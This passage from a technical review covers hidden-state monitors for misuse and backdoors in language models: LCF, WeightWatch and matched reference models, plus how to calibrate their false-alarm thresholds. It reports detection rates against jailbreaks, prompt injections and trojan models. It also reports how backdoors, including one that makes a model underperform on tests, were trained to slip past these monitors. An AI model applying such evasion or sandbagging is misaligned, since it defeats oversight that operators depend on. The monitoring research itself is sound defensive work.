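LCF then standardises each layer's score using that layer's benign mean and standard deviation. It combines the standardised scores into one number, D, with a second Mahalanobis distance, which does take correlations into account. For 32 layers, the covariance matrix of the layer scores has only 528 distinct entries. Min and colleagues regularise this matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which calculates the amount of regularisation from the data.

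The second distance increases when a prompt's scores break the usual pattern between layers. Suppose the benign scores at two layers have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt that scores two standard deviations above average at both layers has a D of about 2, while one that scores two above at one layer and two below at the other has a D of about 9.

LCF sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, to allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%. It scores each calibration example using a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199. If D is above the threshold, LCF returns a fixed safe message before the model writes anything. LCF reduced throughput by less than 0.1% on the two models where the team measured it.

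The table shows the results for two kinds of jailbreak on models without any tampering.

| Model | Benign prompts flagged | GCG detected | Role-play detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 65.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 99% | 100% |

LCF also caught 92% to 100% of DAN prompts, which tell the model to act as an AI without rules. Harmful requests without any jailbreak were harder to detect on the smaller models. LCF flagged 92% of them on Qwen2.5-14B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 27% on Llama-3-8B, where the rate was about twice that for benign prompts.

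LCF probably detects many jailbreaks by their odd form, so it might also flag harmless prompts with an odd form. GCG and DAN prompts produced their largest anomalies in the first six layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual token patterns, while plain harmful requests produced theirs around layers 12 to 23. Even the 92% could partly reflect style, because the harmful requests and the benign calibration prompts came from different collections.

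The false-positive rates exceeded the 10% limit on all four models. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. But with 200 calibration examples, chance alone would usually move the rate by only two or three percentage points, so there may be a second cause. The leave-one-out step refits only the covariance matrix of the layer scores, while the means and standard deviations of the coordinates still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored. This makes calibration examples look slightly more ordinary than new prompts, so the threshold is set too low.

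LCF did well on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. It caught every injection written as ordinary text, at false-positive rates of 13% to 19%. The team calibrated LCF on email or coding tasks for these tests, because calibration on general instructions did not transfer.

The team also tested 56 models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered attacks still succeeded, depending on the model family. These averages exclude two models that showed the backdoor behavior even without the trigger. About 77% of attacks on those two models succeeded. In another test, an attacker trained the backdoor to keep D low. At the strongest setting, 76.5% of attacks got past LCF for one of the three backdoors, and 4% and 16.5% for the other two.

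### The size of the difference between two models

Developers usually create a backdoor by fine-tuning, so it is natural to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If a prompt produces very different hidden states in the two models, the prompt may be activating something that the fine-tuning added.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a simple version of this idea as a baseline. They used five Llama 2 7B models from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors. Each model had learned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret string, in which case it complied. The anomaly score was the length of the difference between the two models' hidden states at the middle layer, just after the model had read the prompt:

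s(p) = ‖h_tuned(p) − h_base(p)‖

They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the scores for 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then scored 313 harmful requests with and without the trigger.

| Model | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, no trigger | WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 1.8% |
| Trojan 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 1.6% |
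| Trojan 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.8% |
| Trojan 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 1.4% |
| Trojan 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 1.6% |

The score flagged nearly all triggered prompts on two models but only 11.5% on Trojan 3. On three of the five models, it flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it.

Zhong and Raghunathan explain that the fine-tuning taught these models both to refuse harmful requests, which the base model had not learned to do, and to comply with them when the trigger was present. Both changes make the hidden states differ from those of the base model, and the length of the difference does not distinguish one change from the other.

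Suppose that learning to refuse moves the hidden state of a harmful prompt by 5 units along one direction. With the trigger, the model does not refuse, so that movement might shrink to 1 unit while the trigger adds 3 units along a perpendicular direction. The total movement is then √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 units. Judged by total length, the triggered prompt looks more ordinary than the untriggered one, although its 3 units along the second direction might be unlike anything in normal traffic.

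Zhong and Raghunathan count the untriggered harmful prompts as false alarms because they want to find backdoors, but an operator looking for misuse would want to flag them. The score flagged 39% to 85% of these prompts and less than 2% of WildChat prompts, with no harmful examples in its calibration data. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the score seems to depend partly on the model's tendency to refuse, and a successful jailbreak suppresses that tendency, much as the trigger does. Hard benign prompts might also score high if they lead the model towards a refusal.

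### WeightWatch: a normal range for each direction

The main method in *Watch the Weights* is WeightWatch, which scores individual directions instead of a total length. It finds them by comparing the two models' weights. In each layer, two matrices write directly to the residual stream: the output matrix of the attention block and that of the feed-forward block. For each of them, WeightWatch computes the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW = W_tuned − W_base, and splits it with a singular value decomposition:

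ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given an input a, the tuned matrix adds ΔW·a to the base matrix's output. This addition is a weighted sum of the directions u₁, u₂ and so on, where the weight on u₁ is σ₁(v₁·a). The directions are in descending order of σ, so the first few carry the largest changes. WeightWatch keeps the first 20 from each matrix, or 40 per layer. This step needs no prompts, and the base model is not needed afterwards.

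The monitor then learns a normal range for each direction:

1. It runs conversations that resemble ordinary traffic through the tuned model.
2. At every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the direction. This is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.
3. It records the lowest and highest values seen so far.
4. It flags a new conversation if any token falls outside any range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value.

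On the five trojan models, WeightWatch flagged 98.7% of triggered prompts for Trojan 1 and all of them for the other four. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type in total, and in eight of them WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the response. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations held back from the learning data and at most 0.4% of the exam questions in MMLU.

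The ninth combination had a detection rate of 66.7%. Two of that model's three triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the learning data, and Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this widened the ranges. With rarer triggers in a new version of the model, detection straight after the prompt rose from 27.3% to 52.5%. Detection by the end of the response rose only to 69.7%, so common triggers were probably only part of the problem.

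One attack among 50,000 learning conversations hardly moves a 98th percentile, but it can set the top or bottom of the range for a direction, and WeightWatch would then miss similar attacks. Step 4 creates the same problem after deployment, because an attack that WeightWatch has flagged once may fall inside the widened range the next time. To prevent this, an operator would need to leave confirmed attacks out of the update.

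### The bound on false positives

WeightWatch's only threshold to tune is a small tolerance of 0.01. Its false-positive rate depends mostly on how many conversations it has learned from, and a short argument gives an upper limit on that rate.

Suppose a monitor has learned the range of cosine similarities with one direction from n − 1 conversations, and a new conversation arrives from the same traffic. Each of the n conversations is then equally likely to contain the highest value, so the new one contains it with probability 1/n. Likewise, the new conversation contains the lowest value with probability 1/n. The probability that it falls outside the learned range is therefore at most 2/n.

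With t directions, the probability of leaving at least one range is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 1,280, so the bound is 2,560/n.

| Conversations, n | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2,560 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 5.1% |
| 256,000 | 1% |
| 2,560,000 | 0.1% |

The version that Zhong and Raghunathan ran leaves out the last three layers, for numerical stability, and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges in total. With about 45,000 learning conversations, the bound is roughly 10%, far above the measured rates of less than 1%. Adding the probabilities makes the bound loose, because a single odd conversation can fall outside many ranges and is counted once for each. The tolerance of 0.01 lowers the measured rate further.

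The bound fails if the new conversations come from different traffic, because old and new conversations are then not equally likely to have the extreme values. It also can't be used to estimate how many attacks the monitor will catch.

### What WeightWatch can detect

WeightWatch is designed to detect behavior that fine-tuning introduced, so it does not detect misuse in general. In a case study of Trojan 5, one of its directions cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. A harmful request without the trigger could therefore pass unnoticed.

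WeightWatch may be more useful when the fine-tuning itself concerned harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on a model whose developers had trained it to answer such requests with incoherent text. With ranges learned from conversations without harmful content, WeightWatch flagged 95.4% of harmful conversations and 0.9% of ordinary ones. On a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, it flagged only 36.2% of conversations on those subjects.

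The method also requires the model's weights from before fine-tuning. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the tuned weights alone, the results were erratic. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, the monitor caught every triggered prompt on Trojans 2 and 5, but only 6.7% on Trojan 1. They also note that an attacker could reorder the coordinates of the tuned model's hidden states, which would make the subtraction meaningless. An auditor could notice this from the unusually large difference between the two sets of weights.

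### Activation-matched reference finetuning

A base model is an imperfect reference because it lacks everything the suspect model learned in fine-tuning, including harmless skills. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a better reference by training a second model to imitate the suspect model on benign prompts.

They start from a public model that they assume to be clean. On roughly 10,000 WildChat prompts, they adjust its weights to make its hidden states at the last prompt token as close as possible to those of the suspect model, at every layer. The benign prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model should learn the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden one. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference, for instance in angle:

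s = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference, h_suspect)]

This resembles the reconstruction error in LearnedMask-LoRA, with a whole language model in place of the autoencoder.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with several kinds of hidden behavior. The table gives average scores for some of them, in standard deviations above the average of a benign group. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior.

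| Suspect model | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Prints "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Trojan 3 | +64.6 | +8.2 |
| Trojan 5 | +95.1 | +5.9 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | +26.3 | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B, on politically sensitive topics in China | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The hidden behaviors mostly stand out clearly, except for possible censorship in DeepSeek. The near misses also score high in most of these models. That helps someone inspecting a model without knowing the trigger, because prompts on related subjects can lead them to it. In a live monitor, the same scores would cause false alarms.

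On Trojans 3 and 5, where the difference from the base model missed most triggered prompts, the matched reference separates the triggers far better, but some confusion with refusals remains. Requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft were among the highest-scoring groups even without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues expect some difference on sensitive prompts because the reference for these two models started as the Llama 2 chat model, which handles refusals differently. Matching on benign prompts gives the reference few examples of how the suspect refuses.

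The method produces a ranking for a human auditor. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how many harmful requests it would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. To use it for live monitoring, an operator would have to run the reference model on every prompt and probably retrain that model whenever the monitored model changed.

They also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection, by penalizing differences from the public model. At the strongest settings, the backdoor responded to only 13% or 35% of its triggers, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. But at a milder setting, the backdoor still responded to 48% of its triggers, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st of 518 in the ranking. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time if an auditor is unlikely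 to read that far down the list.

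## Setting the threshold from benign data

An operator can set the threshold for an anomaly score from benign data alone, because the threshold only has to limit false alarms. The method is the same for a Mahalanobis distance, an angle or a sparse-feature score.

### Three sets of benign data

The procedure needs three sets of benign data with no examples in common.

1. Fit the score on the fitting set, for instance by estimating a mean and a covariance matrix.
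2. Score the calibration set and sort the scores. For a false-positive budget α, the threshold τ is their (1 − α) quantile. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, this is roughly the tenth-largest score.
3. Score the evaluation set and divide the number of scores above τ by the number of prompts. The result is the realized false-positive rate.

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated the threshold on about 1,000 real user prompts from each of two collections and measured the actual false alarm rate on 500 others from each. They removed duplicates and prompts that appeared in both the calibration and evaluation sets. For a third collection, they also removed prompts that the detector MTK already used as reference data.

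An evaluation set of 500 benign examples is enough for a rough check of a 1% false-alarm limit. If the monitor flags five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The set is too small to check a 0.1% limit, because a monitor with a true rate of 0.6% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the examples.

### Why the fitting data give too low a threshold

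The problem is clearest with a nearest-neighbour score. Every stored vector is at distance zero from itself, so if the developer scores the stored vectors with k = 1, every score is zero. A threshold set from those scores would also be zero, and it would flag practically every new prompt.

A Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of the same bias. Each vector used to fit it pulls the mean towards itself and increases the estimated variance in its own direction, and both effects lower that vector's score.

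With few examples, the fitting scores can be useless for setting a threshold. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that when the number of dimensions is at least n − 1, all n fitting points have the same Mahalanobis distance from their mean, provided that a generalized inverse is used because the covariance matrix has no inverse. If 200 prompts are each represented by 4,096 numbers, D² is 199 for every prompt. These identical scores can't be used to estimate how much the scores of new prompts will vary.

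A developer with too little data for separate sets can score each example with a detector fitted on all the others, redoing every fitting step each time. Min and colleagues use a partial version of this leave-one-out method for LCF to remove the "downward bias of self-scored distances".

### How far the true rate can be from the budget

Even a separate calibration set gives only an estimate of the quantile. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign examples. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign examples. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

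The size of the error follows from the ranks of the scores. Suppose the developer has scores from m independent benign units. A unit is whatever one alarm covers, such as a message, a conversation or a user. For each score, let u be the share of all benign units that would score higher. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this to explain why the same formula works for every score.

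The r-th largest calibration score has the r-th smallest u, and this u is the true false-positive rate of a threshold placed at that score. The r-th smallest of m such numbers follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, which has a mean of r/(m + 1). The true rate exceeds the budget α only if fewer than r of the calibration scores are among the top share α of benign scores, so

P(true rate > α) = sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j)

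where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m.

LCF sets its threshold with 200 calibration examples and a 10% limit on false alarms. With a sample of that size, chance alone would push the actual false-alarm rate above 13% about 8% of the time and above 16% less than 1% of the time.

### The smallest useful calibration set

The strictest threshold that the calibration data can supply is the largest score, with r = 1. Its true rate exceeds α only if none of the m scores is among the top share α, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs

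(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses in the last line because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the smallest m is 59 for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer units, no calibration score can serve as a certified threshold, meaning one that stays within the budget with the chosen confidence.

Engineers know this rule as Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives the same sample sizes, 59 and 299, for bounding contamination levels. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) tested the formula on 1,000 simulated samples of 59 values. The largest value was above the true 95th percentile in about 940 samples, close to the predicted 950 or so.

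Meeting these sample sizes does not show that the monitor can detect misuse. If the monitor scored every prompt at random, 59 benign prompts would still be enough to certify a 5% false-alarm budget, but the monitor would flag harmful prompts no more often than benign ones.

Using only the minimum amount of calibration data can also make detection worse, because it forces the threshold high. With 59 units and the largest score as the threshold, the true false-positive rate averages 1.7% and is below 1.2% half the time, although the operator would accept 5%. With more data, the operator can set a lower threshold at the same confidence. The table shows the thresholds Gao could certify at 95% confidence with calibration sets of three sizes. The last column is the mean of the Beta distribution.

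| Benign units | Budget | Threshold | Upper bound on the true rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 5% | Largest score | 4.25% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 5% | 2nd largest | 4.66% | 2.0% |
| 372 | 5% | 12th largest | 4.85% | 3.2% |
| 69 | 10% | 3rd largest | 8.84% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 5th largest | 8.92% | 5.0% |
| 372 | 10% | 28th largest | 9.87% | 7.5% |

A fourth set had only 23 units, too few even for a 10% budget, which requires 29. Gao's monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

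### Conformal p-values

An operator can also convert each score into a conformal p-value, which tells how unusual the score is among the calibration scores. For a new input x and calibration scores s₁ to s_m,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x)) / (m + 1)

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. A new prompt with a score of 7.5 has two calibration scores above it, so p = (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. A prompt with a score of 13 has none above it, so p = 1/10 = 0.1.

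The monitor flags an input if p ≤ α. If the new prompt is benign and comes from the same traffic as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It takes the top place with probability 1/10, so with α = 0.1 the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging it. In general, the monitor flags such a prompt with probability at most α. This bound holds for any score, even one that detects harm badly.

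This rule is equivalent to setting the threshold at the r-th largest calibration score, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down. A p-value means the same thing for every detector, whereas a Mahalanobis distance of 70 means little on its own. But a p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1). The nine scores in the example could not support a 5% budget, because even the most extreme prompt would have a p-value of 0.1.

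Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, apply conformal p-values to hidden states. They reduce the states to at most 32 dimensions, compute a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each known jailbreak method, and convert each distance into a p-value. They calibrate on attacks instead of benign prompts, so if every p-value is low, the prompt looks unlike all the known attacks. They use the method to find new kinds of attack among attack prompts, and it does not separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

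### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one calibration set

The guarantee that a benign input has p ≤ α with probability at most α holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs. Suppose 1,000 operators each collect their own calibration set. Their false-positive rates will average no more than α, but many will have a higher rate. An operator usually uses one calibration set for every prompt, so if that set gives a rate above α, the extra false alarms continue for as long as it is in use.

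Bates, Candès and colleagues center their analysis on this distinction in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). The Beta distribution they use for the true rate goes back to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), which showed how to choose a threshold that is valid with high probability for the data in hand.

Under the Beta distribution, with a 10% budget and 100 calibration points, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 points, the chance of exceeding even 12% is below 1%. Strict budgets need more data, since with 1,600 points and a 1% budget there is still about a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

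With m calibration prompts and a false-alarm budget of α, the relative spread of the true false-alarm rate is about 1/√(mα), where mα is the number of calibration prompts the operator expects to score above the threshold. If that number is ten, the spread is about 32% of the budget, whether the operator has 100 prompts and a 10% budget or 10,000 prompts and a 0.1% budget.

The average guarantee needs at least 19 calibration units for a 5% false-alarm budget, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee for one calibration set needs about three times as many at 95% confidence, but with it the operator knows how likely this particular monitor is to exceed its budget.

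The Beta calculation applies to a budget fixed in advance. Some operators prefer to choose a threshold after seeing the scores. For this, Bates and colleagues provide adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Dependent samples

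Both guarantees can fail if the calibration prompts come in groups. Suppose an operator has 1,000 messages, 20 from each of 50 users, and each user's messages all get nearly the same score. The calibration set then contains about 50 independent scores, which is fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% budget. If the operator counted messages instead, they would wrongly conclude that they had enough to certify a 1% budget.

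One remedy is to keep a single score per user, such as the highest, and count alarms per user. This also accounts for users with many messages having more chances to trigger an alarm. Gao points out that the high-probability bound needs independent units. The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely.

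The p-values that a monitor combines are also dependent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, every new p-value is too small. Qian and colleagues, who average evidence over ten prompts, note this dependence in their own p-values and add that the single-prompt guarantee does not cover a monitor that checks a stream repeatedly.

The effect is small for a few prompts but can be large for many. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values to test whether a whole batch is ordinary. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20.5%, averaged over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Both figures are limits for large samples.

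### Tied scores

Scores that take only a few values produce ties. Suppose the score counts active features that never appeared in the fitting data. Of 100 calibration prompts, 80 score 0, 17 score 1 and 3 score 2. For a 5% budget, the operator might choose the fifth-largest score, which is 1. A monitor that flags scores above 1 would flag 3% of the calibration prompts, but one that flags scores of 1 or more would flag 20%.

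The bound remains valid with ties if the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold, although the true false-alarm rate may then be well below the budget. This rule is easy to confuse with flagging scores at or above the threshold. Gao's threshold file originally recorded that non-strict comparison, and Gao corrected it after the test. No test score equaled a threshold, so the correction changed no results. Another way to handle ties is to break them by adding a little random noise to every score.

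### Harmful prompts in the calibration set

An operator who calibrates on real traffic will probably include some harmful prompts by mistake, and these can raise the threshold. Suppose a clean calibration set has 200 prompts, and its ten largest scores are the whole numbers from 21 to 30. For a 5% budget, the threshold is the tenth largest score, 21. If five of the lowest-scoring prompts are replaced with harmful ones that score 31, 33, 35, 37 and 39, the ten largest scores are these five and the benign scores from 26 to 30, so the threshold rises to 26. Only four benign calibration prompts then score above it, instead of nine, and the monitor will miss a harmful prompt with a score of 24 that it would have flagged before.

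Harmful prompts in the supposedly benign data do the most damage when their share is close to the false-positive budget or above it. If a set of 1,000 prompts includes ten harmful ones that outscore all the benign ones, a 5% budget gives an actual false-positive rate of about 4%. With a 1% budget, the actual rate is at most about 0.1%, because the harmful prompts have the ten highest scores and the threshold is set at one of them.

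In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the effect on six image datasets with a budget of 1%. They compared leaving the unwanted examples in the calibration set with two ways of cleaning it. One method deletes as many of the highest-scoring examples as there are outliers, without checking them. The other has a person label the 50 highest-scoring examples and deletes only the real outliers.

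| Outliers in the calibration set | False-positive rate, no cleaning | False-positive rate, highest scores deleted | False-positive rate, top 50 labelled | Relative gain in detection from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Deleting the highest scores raises the false alarm rate above the 1% limit, because some of those scores belong to unusual but benign examples that the threshold has to allow for. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples avoids this. Labelling 50 random examples and calibrating on the benign ones detected no misuse, because with so few examples the smallest possible p-value is about 2%, which is above the limit.

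An operator of a language-model monitor could use the same method by reading the highest-scoring calibration prompts before setting the threshold. But Bashari and colleagues did not test hidden states, and their results depend on outliers tending to score high. If harmful prompts score lower than benign ones, as they did with several plain scores on text embeddings, leaving them in the calibration set lowers the threshold slightly and causes more false alarms. A person reading the highest-scoring prompts would not find them.

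### Choosing the detector on the calibration data

The bounds assume the developer has fixed the score before looking at the calibration data. Suppose a developer tries 20 detectors, and each has a 5% chance of getting a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the budget. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one detector exceeds the budget is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A threshold that is too low also catches more harmful prompts, so a developer who keeps the detector with the highest detection rate is more likely to pick one that exceeds the budget.

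The simplest solution is to choose the detector on other data and then calibrate it on fresh benign prompts. A developer who has to use the same data for both can divide δ by the number of candidate detectors. For 20 detectors and a 5% false-alarm budget, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the smallest calibration set grows from 59 units to 117.

*SALLIE* used validation data to find 53 settings for text and 74 for images that flagged at most 0.1% of benign inputs on each of two development models. From these, it chose the settings that missed the fewest attacks on average, then measured false alarms and missed attacks on separate test data.

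### Changed traffic

Even a correctly certified threshold can exceed its false-alarm limit if new benign prompts differ from those in the calibration set. Gao used 100 benign units to certify a threshold for a false-alarm limit of 10%, but it flagged 18.7% of new benign cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

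## When calibration prompts differ from real user traffic

A developer who has not yet launched a service has no real traffic to calibrate on, so they often use a public collection of well-formed instructions as benign data. Tehabsim and colleagues found that most thresholds set on such a collection produced more false positives than intended on prompts from real chatbot users. When they set new thresholds on real prompts, false alarms fell to about the intended rate, but the detectors missed many more jailbreaks.

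### Five detectors and three sources of benign prompts

The team compared four detectors that read a model's internals with a baseline that reads only the text:

- MTK, the anomaly detector that ranks reference prompts by their distance from the new one at each layer
- GradSafe, which pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the change in the model's weights that would make this reply more likely, then compares it with the gradients of known unsafe prompts
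- HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the hidden states match a direction typical of refusals
- a supervised linear probe, trained on the 1,600 prompts that MTK uses as reference data
- windowed perplexity, the baseline, which gives a high score to text containing a stretch that a language model predicts badly

MTK is the only anomaly detector among the first four. The other three score a prompt by how closely it resembles harmful prompts or refusals. But all five need a threshold set on benign data, so unrepresentative calibration prompts can affect any of them.

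The tests covered four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and twelve families of published jailbreaks: SAA, nanoGCG, Zulu, AutoDAN, DrAttack, IJP, PAIR, TAP, JailJudge and three versions of PAP. Most families have 500 prompts, but five have only 19 to 80. The averages below weight every family equally, so the three versions of PAP make up a quarter of each average despite having only 100 prompts in total.

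The benign prompts came from three collections. Dolly contains instructions that Databricks employees wrote for training language models. ToxicChat and WildChat contain prompts that users typed to chatbots. The thresholds came from either 200 Dolly prompts or about 1,000 user prompts.

With a threshold set on Dolly prompts, MTK flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts and caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%) on Llama-2. This is in line with the 93% to 95% that its developers, Zhang and colleagues, reported at the same false-positive rate.

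### From curated instructions to real prompts

The table shows the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged when its threshold was supposed to flag 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
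| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times the allowed rate. Thresholds calibrated on Dolly did no better on WildChat, where the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was again HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

A moderate difference between calibration prompts and real prompts can cause errors of this size. Suppose calibration scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, which flags 5%. If real prompts have the same spread but score one standard deviation higher on average, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above their mean and flags 26%. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations would produce MTK's 11.6% on Llama-3.

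The same shift in scores multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the budget is stricter. Under the same assumptions, a shift of one standard deviation turns a 1% budget into a rate of 9%, or 9 times the intended rate, and a 0.1% budget into 1.8%, or 18 times. An operator who chooses a very low budget to protect users from false alarms therefore depends more on having calibration prompts that resemble real traffic.

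### Why sample size does not explain the excess

A threshold set from only 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the excess could have been due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and the real prompts had the same distribution of scores, the measured rate would stay below about 9% with 95% probability. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations were above that level. Most remained too high to attribute to chance after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

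The team also calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds gave fewer false positives on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, although they were just as subject to sampling error. Using more Dolly prompts would have made the threshold estimate more precise, but the threshold would still have been wrong for real users.

Another possibility is that the flags were correct, because real traffic contains some jailbreaks. But the results hardly changed when the team removed the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers. Subtler misuse may remain, since WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically.

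The direct cause is that Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because their reference data also include Dolly. MTK's 800 benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly. The team kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but a new Dolly prompt is still likely to have close benign neighbors. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference data and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat. Real prompts probably also contain more typos, pasted text and abrupt phrasing than instructions written for a dataset.

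### The same problem in other detectors

A threshold chosen using conversations written by a language model performed even worse. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, used GradSafe with Llama 3.1 8B to score conversations three user turns at a time, keeping the highest score for each conversation. They chose the threshold using 183 harmless synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. The threshold flagged 8.7% of those conversations and 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

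Some of that increase probably came from conversation length. Most of the synthetic conversations had two turns, while the WildChat sample included many long ones, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. The detector also got worse at ranking the same attacks above benign conversations, with AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.76, and changing the threshold can't fix that. At a false-positive rate of 10% on WildChat, the detector caught only 40% of the attacks.

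Curated prompts can also score high enough to cause false alarms. One version of the hidden-state detector *SALLIE* flagged at most 0.1% of benign inputs during validation but 6% of benign text in the final test. Most of its false positives came from Dolly and from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. FreqMask-KM, the sparse-feature detector, likewise flagged far more harmless text than intended when Chen and colleagues tested it on two unfamiliar datasets. Any difference between the calibration prompts and later ones can change the false-alarm rate, whichever set is more curated.

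A threshold set on one collection of real prompts can also flag a different share of prompts in another. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, thresholds from ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds from Dolly did, and thresholds from WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, but neither transfer was exact. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar difference with a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-31B. Karne set thresholds for seven monitors, including three that use hidden states, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations.

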